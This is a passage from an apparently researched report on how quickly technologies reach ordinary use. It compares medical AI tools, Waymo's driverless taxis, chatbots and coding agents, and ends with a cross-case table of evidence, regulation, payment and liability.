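The JAMA study did not measure whether the answers were right or whether patients did better. A third of the questions were about treatment and only 14 percent about diagnosis, whereas most published tests of medical AI have focused on diagnosis and exam questions. Depending on the specialty, between 35 and 88 percent of questions fell outside the doctor's field, where mistakes are hardest to spot. Other studies, including one from the Mayo Clinic, have found the app's answers generally accurate. None of these studies is comparable to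 a landmark trial, so the delay from proof to practice can't be calculated for chat assistants.

### Patients who consult a chatbot first

A patient who asks a general chatbot about a rash or a blood test needs even less permission than a doctor does. The patient doesn't have to enter a licence number, no clinic has to offer the service, and no insurer has to agree to pay.

Doctors see only part of this use. In the American Medical Association's survey, 30 percent of doctors thought most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8 percent said most of their patients told them so, and 29 percent had never had a patient mention it. The survey did not ask patients, so these figures rely on doctors' guesses and reports. Still, they suggest that measuring patients' use through medical records or doctors' reports would make adoption look much slower than it is.

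Doctors' approval of patients using AI depends on the question. Sixty-eight percent wanted patients to use it at least sometimes for questions about medicines and side effects, and 64 percent for general health questions. But 49 percent would never or rarely want them to use it to interpret pathology results, and 46 percent said the same of X-rays and other scans. Opinions like these could delay a hospital's purchase of AI for years, but they do little to stop patients from asking a chatbot about their results at home.

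## Driverless taxis

Anyone with a phone can consult a medical chatbot, and its operator needs only more computing power to serve more people. A driverless taxi also runs on software, but someone has to build and charge every car, and in some states several public bodies must approve the service before it can carry passengers. As with autonomous AI in medicine, nobody reviews the software's decisions before they take effect. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has run such a service the longest.

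### From a desert race to 15 cities

In 2005, five driverless cars finished a 132-mile desert race organised by the US Defense Department's research agency. Google hired some of the engineers and in 2009 started its own project, which later became Waymo.

The project's start and the 2020 opening below come from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The first two ride counts come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and the number of cities comes from Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting service, collected the other recent figures from company statements and recall filings.

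| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Google starts its self-driving car project | 2009 |
| A blind man rides alone on public streets in Austin, Texas | October 2015 |
| Waymo announces tests near Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody at the wheel | November 2017 |
| Paid rides begin near Phoenix, with a safety driver | December 2018 |
| Paid rides without a driver open to the public there | October 2020 |
| 10,000 paid rides a week | May 2023 |
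| 250,000 paid rides a week | April 2025 |
| 500,000 paid rides a week | March 2026 |
| 15 US cities and 4,488 vehicles | October–November 2026 |

The public waited 11 years for a driverless taxi, counting from the start of the project, or five years counting from the Austin ride. People in Austin couldn't book a Waymo until March 2025, more than nine years after that first ride.

Waymo's weekly rides doubled about every five months between May 2023 and April 2025. The next doubling took 11 months, and since March 2026 Waymo has said only that it provides more than half a million rides a week. State records show about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier but only 8 percent above the previous peak in April (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

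### What the industry expected

Company leaders made many dated promises in the 2010s, often while trying to attract investors and engineers.

| Forecast | Made | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Sergey Brin: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars | 2012 | 2017 | Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Lyft's John Zimmer: most Lyft rides will be in self-driving cars | 2016 | 2021 | Still a small minority in 2026 |
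| Ford: mass-produced taxis without steering wheels | 2016 | 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving venture in 2022 |
| General Motors: driverless taxis in big cities | 2017 | 2019 | Public rides began in 2022 and stopped in 2023 |
| Waymo: up to a million trips a day in one model of car | 2018 | About 2022 | Just over half a million a week in 2026, in all its cars |
| Tesla's Elon Musk: more than a million robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | First paid rides in 2025, with an employee in the front seat |

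Brin's forecast was off by about three years. Forecasts of scale were much further off, and Waymo still provides about a fourteenth of the trips it once thought possible by 2022. Forecasters saw a working car and concluded that the hard part was over, but developers still had to make it reliable in unusual situations and then build thousands of copies.

Newer forecasts have also been too optimistic. Based on growth up to April 2025, eWeek projected that Waymo could reach a million weekly rides by early 2026. Waymo itself aimed for a million by the end of 2026, which FutureSearch now considers very unlikely.

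### Permits in California and Arizona

Driverless taxis in California need approval from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means opening the service to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) controls paid passenger transport. CPUC (2026), a letter approving Waymo's latest expansion, refers to a pilot stage without fares and a later stage with them. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver, and only six have one to test without.

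Arizona required far less of companies. Its governor opened the roads to self-driving cars by executive order in 2015. A second order in 2018 let companies operate without a driver if they confirmed in writing that their cars could obey traffic law and stop safely after a failure.

Permits do not seem to have been the main obstacle to driverless taxis. Waymo took the drivers out of its cars in Phoenix in 2017, but the city did not get driverless taxis until three years later. Waymo also had permission in California well before it made much use of it. Hawkins (2018) reported that Waymo had received the state's first driverless testing permit, for Mountain View and four neighbouring towns. Waymo did not begin driverless rides in San Francisco until March 2022.

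California's rules probably delayed Waymo somewhat after its employees began taking driverless rides in San Francisco. The utilities commission let the company charge the public for these rides in August 2023, 17 months later. The fare rules added at most those 17 months, and Waymo would have needed some of that time anyway to test and expand its service.

Waymo's 2026 openings in San Diego and Tampa allow a closer comparison. The San Diego service needed California's approval, while Florida requires no similar fare permit. *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) reported in July that Waymo was about to remove its human supervisors in both cities. California approved the San Diego service on 14 August, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported on 2 September that public rides were starting in both. At this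 stage, the extra approval seems to have delayed San Diego little or not at all, although Waymo may have planned the two launches together.

### The end of Cruise

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, received permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco on the same day as Waymo. Less than two months later, on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

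The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe and that the company had at first withheld video of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Cruise then stopped driverless operations in every city, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the business, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

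Cruise changed the software within about five weeks to stop its cars from pulling over after such a crash, so the technical fault was a small part of the delay. Regulators no longer trusted Cruise, and its owner didn't want to keep funding it while it earned that trust back. Waymo kept its permits and grew quickly over the same period, so the accident did not set back every company equally.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

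The two main comparisons of driverless taxis with human drivers both count crashes regardless of who caused them. Waymo publishes one of them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the other, an independent study for IIHS.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo cars | 0.67 | 0.28 |
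| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 82% | 81% |
| Other main result | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to police |

Until June 2025 companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. They judged 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars to be reportable. These judgements are subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases as reportable, which made Waymo look worse.

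Both studies find almost the same reduction in injuries, but they use very different crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo raises its figure to allow for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo estimates a 90 percent reduction for the city, while the rates from Teoh and colleagues imply 76 percent.

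About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, which left fewer people to injure. The independent study is also too small to compare deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers in the same places would have had only about one. Insurance records avoid the problem of police reporting and give a similar result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles with 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

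Waymo's cars are very probably safer than the average driver on the city streets they use, since three methods support that conclusion. The evidence doesn't establish how the cars perform on freeways, which both crash comparisons exclude.

### Construction zones and floods

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them the following May. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 incidents involving closed construction zones. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles to correct the software and began gradually resuming the rides in late July.

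On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed work area on a freeway south of San Francisco, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. From 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways until it can show that its cars respond properly to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo said the recent construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

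*What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the order covered only California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Looser rules would not have kept freeway rides running in those cities, because the company itself wasn't confident enough to continue.

Heavy rain has caused similar interruptions. SFist (2026) reported in May that Waymo had stopped all service in Atlanta and three Texas cities, partly because its cars had driven into flooded areas.

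A situation that one driver rarely meets can be common for a fleet. An American who drives 13,500 miles a year would meet a once-in-a-million-miles event about once in 74 years. Waymo's cars now cover about 6 million miles a week, so they would meet it about six times a week. Each expansion to new roads or weather brings more such events, and engineers can't list them all in advance. The cars still need human help with some of them. Hubbard counts about 162,000 times that remote staff helped a car in California between July and September, or roughly 4 for every 100 rides.

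### Opening another city

AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes how Waymo begins in a new place by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers. Waymo then removes the drivers, admits people from a waiting list, and finally lets anyone book. It adds airports and freeways separately. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced in August that anyone in Dallas could ride, while the company was still testing at an airport and had not started driverless tests on the city's freeways.

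The last stages have become much shorter. The table shows the time from the first drive with no one at the wheel to the date when anyone could book a ride.

| Area | Driverless testing begins | Anyone can book | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | November 2017 | October 2020 | 35 months |
| San Francisco | March 2022 | June 2024 | 27 months |
| Los Angeles | February 2023 | November 2024 | 21 months |
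| Dallas | Late 2025 | August 2026 | About 8 months |
| San Diego and Tampa | July 2026 | October 2026 | About 3 months |

Some of this improvement may reflect the date Waymo counts from, since test cars had been in San Diego since early 2025. Waymo can also open in a city without serving it well. California still supplies roughly two-thirds of its rides. The company grew from six metropolitan areas in February to 15 cities in October, although it had hoped to add more than 20 during the year.

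Every city also needs cars, and a depot where staff can charge, clean and repair them. If the depot is far from the passengers, the cars drive more miles empty, and Waymo's cars carried nobody for almost 48 percent of their California miles between July and September. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand. All this is expensive. Waymo raised $16 billion in February, and the Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, according to Hong.

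Local politics can delay or prevent a launch. San Francisco's officials opposed the 2023 decision on fares but could not block it, because in California the state decides. The state has since given local emergency officials the power to order driverless cars out of an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. In New York, lack of permission holds the service back, however well the cars drive. In February 2026, the governor withdrew a proposal that would have allowed driverless taxis outside New York City.

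### How small the share still is

Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Waymo drives 6 million miles a week, which is about one in every 10,000 miles driven nationally. If half of Waymo's miles are driven without a passenger everywhere it operates, its miles with a passenger are about one in 20,000 of the national total.

Waymo's share of taxi-style rides is larger. Lyft, the smaller of the two big American ride-hailing companies, provided 828 million rides in 2024, or about 16 million a week. Uber is several times bigger, so Waymo probably has a little under 1 percent of the market. Suppose it has 1 percent and the odds, as defined for the logistic curve, rise by 50 percent a year, close to the recent growth in California. Waymo would then reach half of American ride-hailing in about 11 years. It would have to keep adding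 cars, depots and permits at that pace, and its cars would need to be able to use the freeway.

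## Chatbots and coding agents in unregulated work

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 to anyone with a web browser. Unlike a driverless taxi, which needs a depot and, in some states, several permits, ChatGPT needed only servers, and most people paid nothing to use it. No public authority has to approve a chatbot that drafts letters or a program that writes code. These products therefore come closest to showing how long a capability takes to reach ordinary use when no regulator is involved.

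### Chatbots, computers and the internet

By August 2024, 21 months after ChatGPT's release, nearly 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI, according to a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. By comparison, the Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that the internet had reached 20 percent after two years and the personal computer 20 percent after three, the earliest point that researchers could measure. By August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, the same survey, with a revised method, put generative AI use at 54.6 percent.

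The three technologies started from different positions. Bick, Blandin and Deming count from the first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT. The cheapest IBM PC cost $1,565, more than $5,000 in today's money, while a chatbot runs on a phone or laptop the user already owns. Chatbots spread quickly in large part because people had spent decades buying those devices, just as Epic's sepsis alert spread quickly because hospitals had already installed the records software. The older figures also come from government interviews with households, whereas Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed people online, and people who answer online surveys are probably quicker than average to try a chatbot.

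At about the three-year mark, generative AI adoption was 2.7 times computer adoption among adults in general but only 1.6 times at work. Census Bureau surveys found that 25 percent of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, three years after the IBM PC was released, and 47 percent in 1993. Some of the 1984 group were using terminals connected to older machines, so the PC's own share was below 25 percent. Generative AI had reached 28 percent of workers by August 2024 and, in Allen's comparison for the Federal Reserve, 41 percent by the end of 2025.

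Growth has continued since. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62 percent of respondents used AI for work or personal life in May 2026. Nearly 90 percent of those users used it every week but only a quarter every day, or about 55 and 15 percent of everyone surveyed. The polling company Verasight found that 64 percent of American adults used AI tools at least once a month around the turn of the year, though "AI tools" can include more than chatbots. Comparisons over time need care because the Pew Research Center (2026) changed its chatbot question this year. Earlier surveys asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one.

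Nobody can yet say when half of workers will use AI at work. The Stanford lab reports that Gallup's figures and those of Bick, Blandin and Deming are still rising towards 50 percent, while a survey by Hartley and colleagues shows a fall.

Firms are much further behind. Brookings (2026), a briefing paper from the Washington research institution, reports that 17.5 percent of American businesses used AI in February 2026, as did 19.95 percent of European Union firms with at least ten employees in 2025. It also cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which about 70 percent of firms said they actively used AI. The executives used it for about an hour and a half a week. As with the American surveys compared earlier, much of the gap between these figures probably comes from differences in measurement.

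### From suggestions to agents

GitHub launched its Copilot assistant for software developers in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) divides the coding tools since then into three generations. Autocomplete tools, such as the original Copilot, suggest the next lines as the developer types. Synchronous agents write and edit files on the developer's machine while the developer follows along. Asynchronous agents work on a task alone and then propose a change.

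The change from the first generation to the other two happened mostly in 2025. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a synchronous agent, in February, and OpenAI and GitHub launched asynchronous agents in May. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that the best model had about a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person an hour. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), also from METR, adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

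Developers adopted AI coding tools about as fast as the tools appeared. In the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 44 percent of respondents were using AI tools in 2023 and 62 percent in 2024, so use passed half within two years of Copilot's launch. The blogger Philipp Dubach lists three later surveys, the largest covering 121,000 developers, which all found that 90 to 93 percent of developers used the tools. Coding agents may have spread even faster. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that 90 percent of developers in a 2026 JetBrains survey said they used coding agents every week. JetBrains sells programming tools, and its customers may be keener on agents than most developers.

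Estimates of how much code AI writes vary more, because they cover different code. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written functions, which are small units of code, in more than 30 million changes on GitHub. Sonar, a code-quality company, asked 1,149 professionals about their own work, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports Google's figures, which cover only its own code.

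| What the figure counts | Date | Share written by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions in the Python language by US developers on GitHub | Published January 2026 | 29% | *Who is using AI to code?* |
| Code that professionals say AI wrote or significantly assisted | 2025 | 42% | EconoTimes |
| New code, in the JetBrains survey | 2026 | 47% | Cross |
| New code at Google | October 2024 | 25% | The Decoder |
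| New code at Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | The Decoder |
| New code at Google | April 2026 | 75% | The Decoder |

At Google, the odds that AI wrote a given piece of new code tripled in about a year, then tripled again in about six months. That rise is at least as steep as the faster of the two earlier example logistic curves.

A share of code is not a share of the work, however, because Google's engineers still have to review everything the AI writes.

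### Experiments on developers

Early experiments with autocomplete found large gains. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises two studies. Peng and colleagues had developers write the same small web server, and those with Copilot finished 55.8 percent faster. In field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed 26 percent more tasks, and the less experienced gained most.

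METR then ran a trial with experienced developers working on their own projects. Between February and June 2025, 16 open-source developers did 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. According to Fortune, most of them chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the developers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster. Their error is a good reason to distrust any survey that asks people how much time AI saves them.

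The result is also out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first experiment now took 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4 percent less, although both margins of error include zero.

METR (2026) regards even these figures as unreliable. Many developers refused to join if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did join held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One admitted to avoiding anything that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too.

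To get around this, METR has started giving everyone the same task. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training an AI model. Researchers randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it measures only the improvement from one model to the next, on a task with a clear score. But it suggests that a productivity estimate can become outdated within months, and most published estimates are older than that.

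### More code, not much more software

Studies of ordinary work cover far more people than the experiments do, but they can't assign tools at random. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. Engineers who took up the agents had about 24 percent more merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has accepted) than they would have had otherwise, and the gain lasted all four months.

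Two larger studies tracked the work further towards finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers with similarly active developers from a year earlier. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of about 300 million work events to compare 718 firms that adopted AI at different times or not at all. In the table, a commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version that developers publish for others to use.

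| Measure | Developers using all three generations of tool (Demirer and colleagues) | Firms that adopted agents (Chen and Stratton) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many | 30% more |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 23% more |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | not measured |
| Releases | 1.3 times | not measured |
| Tasks and features finished | not measured | no significant change |

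The figures in the first column are probably too high for a typical developer, because people who adopt three generations of tools are unusually keen. The second column's averages include employees who never opened the tool. But the figures in both columns shrink towards the end, and Chen and Stratton's margin of error rules out a rise of more than 12 percent in finished work.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which AI's output and human effort are hard to substitute for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 1 or more would mean that plenty of one could make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version, which gives the two equal weight, is:

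Y = (½ C^(−3) + ½ H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here Y is finished software, C is code, and H is the human work of reviewing, testing and releasing it, each measured relative to its level before AI. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If C doubles and H stays at 1, Y rises by 21 percent. If C becomes infinite, Y rises by only 26 percent. Unlimited code would raise Y much more if people also had less to check, but the model does not predict how soon AI will take over the checking.

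Demand for software has not grown much either. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the apps' first three months has not increased in any of the four. Some of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones, and the data can't separate the two explanations. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where a useful program already has people ready to use it.

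### Research inside the AI companies

If agents speed up any work, it should be the work of the companies that make them, which have the newest models, no purchasing delay and staff who understand the tools.

Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this would mean researchers were more than twice as productive, if each line were as good and as concise as before. That condition is doubtful, because the developers in Demirer and colleagues' study wrote 17 times as many lines but produced 1.3 times as many releases. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

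METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached the figure.

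Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reached a different conclusion about itself in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it with humans still involved. In late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building newer models a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The formal assessment deserves more weight than an interview about new products. The two statements may also describe different things, since a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

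### Hours, wages and output

Outside the AI companies, the measured effects on pay and working time have been close to zero. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their earnings and hours. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time. The records showed no significant change in earnings or hours in any occupation, and the study ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Its data end in 2024, before coding agents were common.

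Newer American evidence on jobs is similar. Chen and Stratton, using records through March 2026, found no measurable change in employment after firms adopted agents, and they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent. For engineers alone, they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 percent, so large job losses in that group remain possible.

In the four-country survey that Brookings describes, about 90 percent of firms also reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives in an Atlanta Fed survey of about 750 were more favourable, but they perceived larger gains than researchers could find in measures such as revenue, according to Fortune (2026). The Atlanta Fed explains the gap by saying that the output will come later. Given the METR trial, it seems just as likely that some executives were mistaken.

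National productivity statistics are hard to interpret. Syverson (2026), an economist, notes that American output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, roughly half the rate of the 1995–2004 boom. The recent rate of about 2.5 percent looks like a break from that slow growth, but *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for changes in hours worked or how intensively firms use their workers and machines.

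A simple calculation suggests why any gains from AI would be hard to see in these figures. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's late-2024 survey, workers who used generative AI reported that it saved them about 5.4 percent of their hours, or 1.4 percent of all working hours once non-users are included. If they were right and turned every saved hour into output, the gain would be about 0.7 percent a year over the two years since ChatGPT. That is less than the gap in growth between the 2010s and now, and ordinary swings in the economy could easily hide it. Coding agents save more time than 2024 chatbots did, but programmers are a small part of the workforce.

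GDP may also miss some of the benefit, because it doesn't count unpaid chores or leisure. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used browsing records from home devices between 2021 and 2024. They found that adopting generative AI increased leisure browsing and left time on productive tasks unchanged, though people may have got more done in that time.

### Delays without a regulator

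Code review has become the slowest step for many software teams. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. A reviewer has to understand code that nobody on the team wrote, and the agent can produce it faster than anyone can read it. Firms could check less, as hospitals did when they switched on untested sepsis alerts, but software teams have a strong reason not to, because the author of a faulty change usually has to repair it.

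Checking for security flaws adds to the reviewer's work. *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026) reports that AI-generated code passed security checks only 55 percent of the time in 2025 tests by the security company Veracode. Veracode sells such checks, and its tests predate the current models. But even a much lower failure rate would matter at Google's volume of code, because an attacker needs only one flaw.

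A firm's purchasing process can delay its use of a tool. The firm typically gathers information, gets approval from its security and legal staff, and runs a small pilot. Chen and Stratton found that the length of this process varied enough between firms, for reasons unrelated to their growth, that they could use it to compare early adopters with late ones. An individual can skip the process by opening a chatbot in a browser, as many doctors did with OpenEvidence.

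Trust grows slowly even after a tool is installed. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a Stack Overflow survey of more than 49,000 people at the end of 2025, which found that developers' trust in AI was falling and that they were "willing but reluctant" to use it. At Microsoft, colleagues' use of the new agent mattered more than anything else the researchers measured. An engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager used it as when nobody did. Engineers who had used the older Copilot were more likely to try the agent, but their odds of continuing to use it were 12 to 15 percent lower.

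Reorganising work takes longer than learning a tool. Brookings reports that Canadian businesses using AI had trained their staff and developed new workflows, and that many small American firms said AI was "not applicable" to what they did. Some of those firms are surely right, but others would have to work out which tasks to hand over, how to check the results and who answers for a mistake, and a small firm may have nobody with time to do it. Spending on reorganisation can also lower measured productivity for a while, since the cost comes before the benefit.

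Contracts can also reverse adoption. Vendors bill for agents by the token, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a report that one Meta employee's use over 30 days could have cost more than $1.4 million. A company whose client forbids it to share code with outsiders has to renegotiate before it can use an agent that runs on someone else's servers. Microsoft began giving some of its engineers Claude Code in late 2025. Soon after the end of April 2026, it told most of them that their licences would end in about a month and that they were to move to Copilot CLI, made by its subsidiary GitHub. Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended their study just before the announcement, because the later fall in Claude Code use would have reflected company policy rather than engineers' preferences.

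## What the cases share and where they differ

Software teams had no regulator to wait for, but purchasing rules, code review and contracts still slowed them, much as payers and staff shortages slowed hospitals. Comparing every case in the same columns makes it harder to pick out only the convenient resemblances.

The start marker in the table is the first dated evidence that the technology worked, except for the COVID-19 vaccine, where it is the release of the virus's genetic sequence. "Missing" marks an event with no reliable public date. The last column names whoever an injured person would normally make a claim against. For the AI products this is partly a guess, because courts have decided so few cases.

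| Case | Start marker | First lawful or commercial use | Latest uptake | Evidence required beforehand | Authorisation required | Who decides to adopt | Who pays | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Trial, 1971 | Missing | 70% of women, 1997 | Trials, for a guideline | Equipment only | Each woman and her doctor | Insurer | Clinic |
| Keyhole gallbladder surgery | First operation, 1985 | 1988 (US) | 60–84% of operations, by age, 1999 | None | None for the operation | Surgeon | Insurer | Surgeon, hospital |
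| COVID-19 vaccine (Pfizer) | Viral sequence, January 2020 | December 2020 | Half of US adults, all brands, May 2021 | Phase III trial | FDA, emergency | Each person | Government | Federal fund; maker shielded |
| Dexamethasone for COVID-19 | Trial result, June 2020 | 1950s, for other illnesses | 75–80% of UK patients on oxygen, January 2021 | None new | None new | Hospital doctor | Health service | Hospital |
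| Sacubitril/valsartan | Trial, 2014 | July 2015 | 13% of eligible outpatients, 2015–2017 | Phase III trial | FDA | Doctor, often with insurer's permission | Insurer, patient | Maker, doctor |
| Electronic health records | Trial, 1976 | Late 1960s | 84% of hospitals, 2015 | None | None | Hospital | Hospital, with subsidy | Hospital |
| Epic's sepsis alert | Missing | 2018 | 731 hospitals on version 2, August 2025 | None | None in practice | Hospital | No extra charge | Hospital, doctor |
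| AI scribes | Missing | Missing; in use by 2023 | 63% of Epic hospitals, June 2025 | None | None | Hospital, then doctor | Hospital | Doctor who signs |
| OpenEvidence | Missing | 2024 | Two-thirds of US doctors, April 2026 | None | None | Doctor | Advertisers | Doctor |
| AI eye test | Trial, 2017 | April 2018 | Under 0.5% of eligible patients, June 2023 | Accuracy trial | FDA | Clinic | Insurer; clinic buys camera | Maker, for the diagnosis |
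| AI prescription renewal | Missing | December 2025 | None without a doctor's approval, mid-2026 | None on renewals | State waiver | Patient | Patient | Company, named doctor |
| Waymo | Ride without a driver, 2015 | 2018 with safety driver; 2020 without | About 1 in 10,000 US miles, 2026 | Company's own safety statement | Two agencies in California, little in Arizona | Company, then passenger | Passenger, investors | Company |
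| Chatbots | Missing | November 2022 | 62% of US survey respondents, May 2026 | None | None | Each person | Mostly the vendor | Unsettled |
| AI coding tools | Missing | June 2022 | 90% of surveyed developers use agents weekly, 2026 | None | None | Developer or firm | Employer | Firm that ships the code |

Six start markers are missing, all for AI products whose makers did not have to show publicly that the products worked. These products can be timed only from launch, which makes their adoption look faster than that of medical practices timed from a trial. HPV vaccination, for example, reached half-use 14 years after its landmark trial but 10 years after its first guideline. Using comparable start markers narrows the gap between medicine and chatbots, but most of it remains.

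### Strength of evidence

Dexamethasone best fits the idea that convincing evidence drives uptake, since its use passed 50% within seven months of one trial result. Sacubitril/valsartan fits less well, because its trial was also convincing but a high price and insurers' conditions helped keep uptake low.

Products that needed no evidence include some of the fastest in the table, such as chatbots, and probably the slowest, electronic records. Evidence seems to matter more after adoption. Keyhole surgery and the sepsis alert both spread before anyone had tested them properly, and their faults were discovered only later. English surgeons cut back on endovascular repair of swollen arteries once long-term results proved unfavorable, so trials can influence whether a technology lasts even when they had little effect on its adoption.

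### Regulation

Prescription renewal in Utah is the clearest example of a delay caused by the law. The service began about two months after the state agreed to waive its rules. Delays can also have other causes. Electronic records needed no regulator's approval and still took 36 years from their first trial to reach half of American hospitals.

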